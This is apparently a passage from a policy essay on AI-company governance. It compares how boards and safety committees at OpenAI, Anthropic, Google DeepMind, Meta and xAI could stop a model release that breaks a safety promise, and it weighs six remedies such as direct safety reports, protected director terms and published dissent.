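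Revisions can weaken a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the earlier one named three internal councils that might review a model, while version 3.0 mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". The earlier text would have been more useful to a director checking whether the right people had approved a release. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its framework's promises and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

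The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. GovAI partly defends Anthropic's change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Executives are more likely to keep a modest promise, but non-executive directors cannot hold them to a pause that the company no longer promises.

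### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Elon Musk controls xAI, so each can decide who sits on his company's board. A director who blocked a release that either of them wanted, even a formally independent one, could lose the seat. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share classes to the arrangements that Zuckerberg and Musk use, but Anthropic's founders share their votes among seven people and cannot use them to fill the trust's four seats.

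The directors of Meta and xAI may also struggle to find out about problems. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta undermines a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from criticising the company. It also says that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A controlling founder who cared about safety could enforce a commitment faster than any committee, and could ignore investors who complained about the cost. But the commitment would last only as long as the founder's interest in it, and the non-executives could only advise the founder to keep it.

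### What research on outside directors suggests

Economists have studied outside directors for decades, mostly at ordinary listed companies. Comparing companies with many and few outside directors can mislead, because a company in trouble may appoint more of them, which makes it look as if they caused the trouble. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) largely avoided this problem by studying US companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors, regardless of how well the companies were doing.

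Performance improved after outsiders joined the boards of companies that were easy for an outsider to learn about, and got worse where the company was hard to learn about.

Advanced AI is probably among the fields where outside directors find it hardest to get the information they need. The technology is hard to understand, much of the evidence is secret, and a test report can be out of date within months. The finding is therefore a reason not to expect safety to improve when an AI developer fills its board with distinguished people from other industries. But Duchin and colleagues measured the performance of companies, not the safety of their products. A director who delays a profitable model may reduce performance by their measure and still be right. The difficulty also varies from person to person. Christiano can learn far more from an hour with a test report than the head of a bank can,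 and a board can help all its directors by hiring staff to explain the report.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, examines whether a chief executive will share information with the board at all. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice but also gives the directors more grounds to interfere. More independent directors are more likely to interfere, so the chief executive may tell them less. A friendlier board can therefore be better for shareholders, because the chief executive tells it more.

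This problem could be bigger at an AI developer. The chief executive in the model needs the board's advice, but Altman and Amodei employ some of the world's leading AI researchers and probably need their directors' technical advice much less, so they have less to gain by being open with the board. OpenAI's agreement to brief its safety committee and California's rule on quarterly staff reports reduce the problem by making some disclosure compulsory.

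Adams and Ferreira also consider separate boards for advice and monitoring, as in Germany, where a chief executive can consult one board without revealing as much to the other. OpenAI's arrangement is formally similar, because the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and the company has its own board. But most of the nonprofit's directors sit on both boards, so Altman would have to assume that anything he told one could reach the other.

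*Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) found that large US industrial companies were less profitable when most of their outside directors served on three or more boards. Those boards were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Boards with a majority of independent but busy directors were no more likely to do so than boards dominated by insiders. Weak companies may attract busy directors, so the study does not prove that lack of time was the cause. It also counts only board seats, not full-time jobs, but somebody who runs a drug company or a bank is at least as short of time.

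More committee work can also weaken a board's advice on strategy. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) found this in boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. The same boards were better at monitoring. Executives' pay was less excessive, the chief executive's job depended more on results, and managers manipulated the accounts less. An AI developer could avoid some of the harm to strategic advice by having a few directors who do little except safety, as OpenAI has begun to do with Kolter and Christiano.

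### One release at four boards

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above a certain level of hacking ability until it has a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. A new model exceeds that level. The filter won't be ready for six weeks, but the chief executive wants to release the model on Monday.

The board of the UK listed company has three executives, five non-executives and a chair. The safety team and the chief executive know about the problem first. Unless an employee contacts one of them, the non-executives may not hear about it until they receive the next board papers, which could be after Monday.

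If the non-executives hear about a release in time, nine people vote, made up of the chair, three executives and five non-executives. If the board has reserved release decisions for itself, the chief executive needs five votes, which means all three executives and two others. If the board has delegated the decision, the objectors need five votes to take it back. The five non-executives are enough if they vote together, even if the chair supports the release. If one of them is absent and the chair sides with the executives, the vote is four to four, and a chair with a casting vote can let the release go ahead.

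Shareholders can remove the objecting directors by a simple majority after 28 days' notice. The filter needs six weeks, so a single large owner could replace the directors and release the model before the filter is ready. If the company had thousands of small shareholders, the filter would probably be ready before anyone had organised a vote.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then makes the first decision, as Stokel-Walker explains. Stelling and colleagues point out that the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the group's participation. The safety committee should hear about the model in its briefing before a major release.

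If the committee still has five members and decides by simple majority, three votes can stop the release. Kolter and Christiano therefore need a vote from one of the three members who also sit on the company's board. If the release can go ahead without the committee's approval, they also have to find out about the missing filter and vote before Monday.

The five committee members also sit on the nonprofit's eleven-member board. The other six directors could outvote them and replace them on the committee. They would not need to give the 28 days' notice required of a UK shareholder, so Kolter is formally easier to remove from his committee than a UK non-executive is from a board. In practice, the six would have to explain to two attorneys general why they had replaced people for insisting on a promised safeguard.

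At Anthropic, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would be among the first to know. They could wait for the filter, ask the board to remove the requirement, or argue that the release adds little risk because rivals already offer similar models.

If the trust has filled all its seats, its directors can vote four to three to keep the requirement. If one of those seats is empty, as it was at the end of October, the vote could tie at three to three. Amodei might then decide it, if the tie-break rule that loops described still applies.

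The trustees must also approve any use of the argument about rivals, so they could refuse even if all seven directors were in favour. But if management decided that an existing safeguard satisfied the policy, it might see no need to ask the board or the trustees for a vote.

The trustees, but not the founders, could remove the trust's directors for blocking the release, though employees might have the final say on the designated seat.

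At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum decides, and non-executives are not known to have a vote. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

The two directors of the UK company might never hear about the missing filter. If they did and both objected, Google could still release a model it already had, and DeepMind Holdings could replace them. Alphabet's directors, like any company's board, could order Pichai to wait, but only if they knew about the filter, and the framework does not require anyone to tell them.

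OpenAI's committee needs the fewest votes to stop the model, and Anthropic's trust-appointed directors are the hardest to remove for stopping it. At all four companies, whether the board stops the model could depend on an employee who knows about the filter and can call a director.

### What each remedy would repair, and at what cost

Six changes could strengthen non-executives without replacing the whole board.

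| Remedy | Criterion it mainly repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff and advisers | Information | Salaries, and more people with access to secrets |
| Direct reports from safety staff | Information | Less trust between staff and managers |
| Internal audit | Information | Scarce experts, and slower work |
| Protected terms | Protection from removal | A bad director is harder to remove |
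| Published dissent | Protection from removal, and some power | Less frank discussion |
| Duty to notify a regulator | Power | A new law and a capable regulator |

Direct reports to non-executives would be the easiest change to make. California's existing rules require a summary once a quarter, but a developer could require the head of testing to tell the chair of its safety committee the same day a model crosses a threshold or someone switches off a monitor. In the four-board example, that message would reach the non-executives before Monday. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, anonymous reports of a breach went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive. The policy promised a route to the directors for complaints about that officer's own conduct. Sending every anonymous breach report to a non-executive as well would be safer. But managers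 would lose the chance to correct mistakes before directors saw them, and some might respond by putting less in writing.

Directors should have their own staff because a message is of little use to them if they cannot understand it. Three or four people who can read test results would cost almost nothing compared with training a model, though at OpenAI the company would have to pay for them. The research by Duchin and colleagues supports this remedy better than any of the others, since having staff directly makes information easier for directors to obtain. The staff must be free to look at everything. BP's expert adviser worked on refineries while the next disaster was developing in drilling.

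Internal auditors check whether managers are doing what they say, and work separately from the teams they check. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal audit in AI risk. The EU's code of practice already asks companies to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor could have asked whether monitors were running on OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Few auditors have the skills for this work, and those who do could earn more building models. Audits also take weeks, so they are better at finding a neglected safeguard than at stopping a release that is days away.

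Protected terms are more controversial. A safety committee member with a fixed term could object to a release without worrying about being replaced the next day. But Fried and Reiter's criticism applies here, because a director whom nobody can remove may also make a terrible decision and stay. Delaying removal would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's nonprofit could adopt a rule that it must publish its reasons for removing a safety committee member and that the removal takes effect only after 60 days. The filter in the example would be ready by then. UK law makes this difficult for a company's directors, because shareholders keep their right to remove them by simple majority. At Meta or xAI, the controlling owner would have to agree to the limit.

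Publishing dissent protects directors in a different way. If a company had to disclose within a month how many directors had opposed a release, removing one of them soon afterwards would look like retaliation. Executives might also compromise to avoid a split vote. The company could leave out technical details that would help attackers. But directors might avoid formal votes or say less in meetings, and a count of votes would miss the informal delays that Kolter described. A yearly list of delayed models, with the reasons for each delay, would show more of the committee's work.

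A duty to notify a regulator would matter most where non-executives can be outvoted. An outvoted director would have to report the planned breach, ideally under rules that also held a named executive responsible for it. Alphabet can refuse any voluntary change at Google DeepMind, so only a law could impose such a duty there. The duty would work only if the regulator understood the report and could act before the release. Adams and Ferreira's model also suggests that a chief executive would have another reason to tell directors less if they had to report to the government. Any such law should therefore require managers to give directors the test results, and penalise managers who withhold anything.

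None of the six makes a director with business ties to the company independent. The easiest remedy is to publish the ties and explain why they do not matter, as UK listed companies already do. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same without changing anyone's powers, and investors and attorneys general could then judge the explanation.
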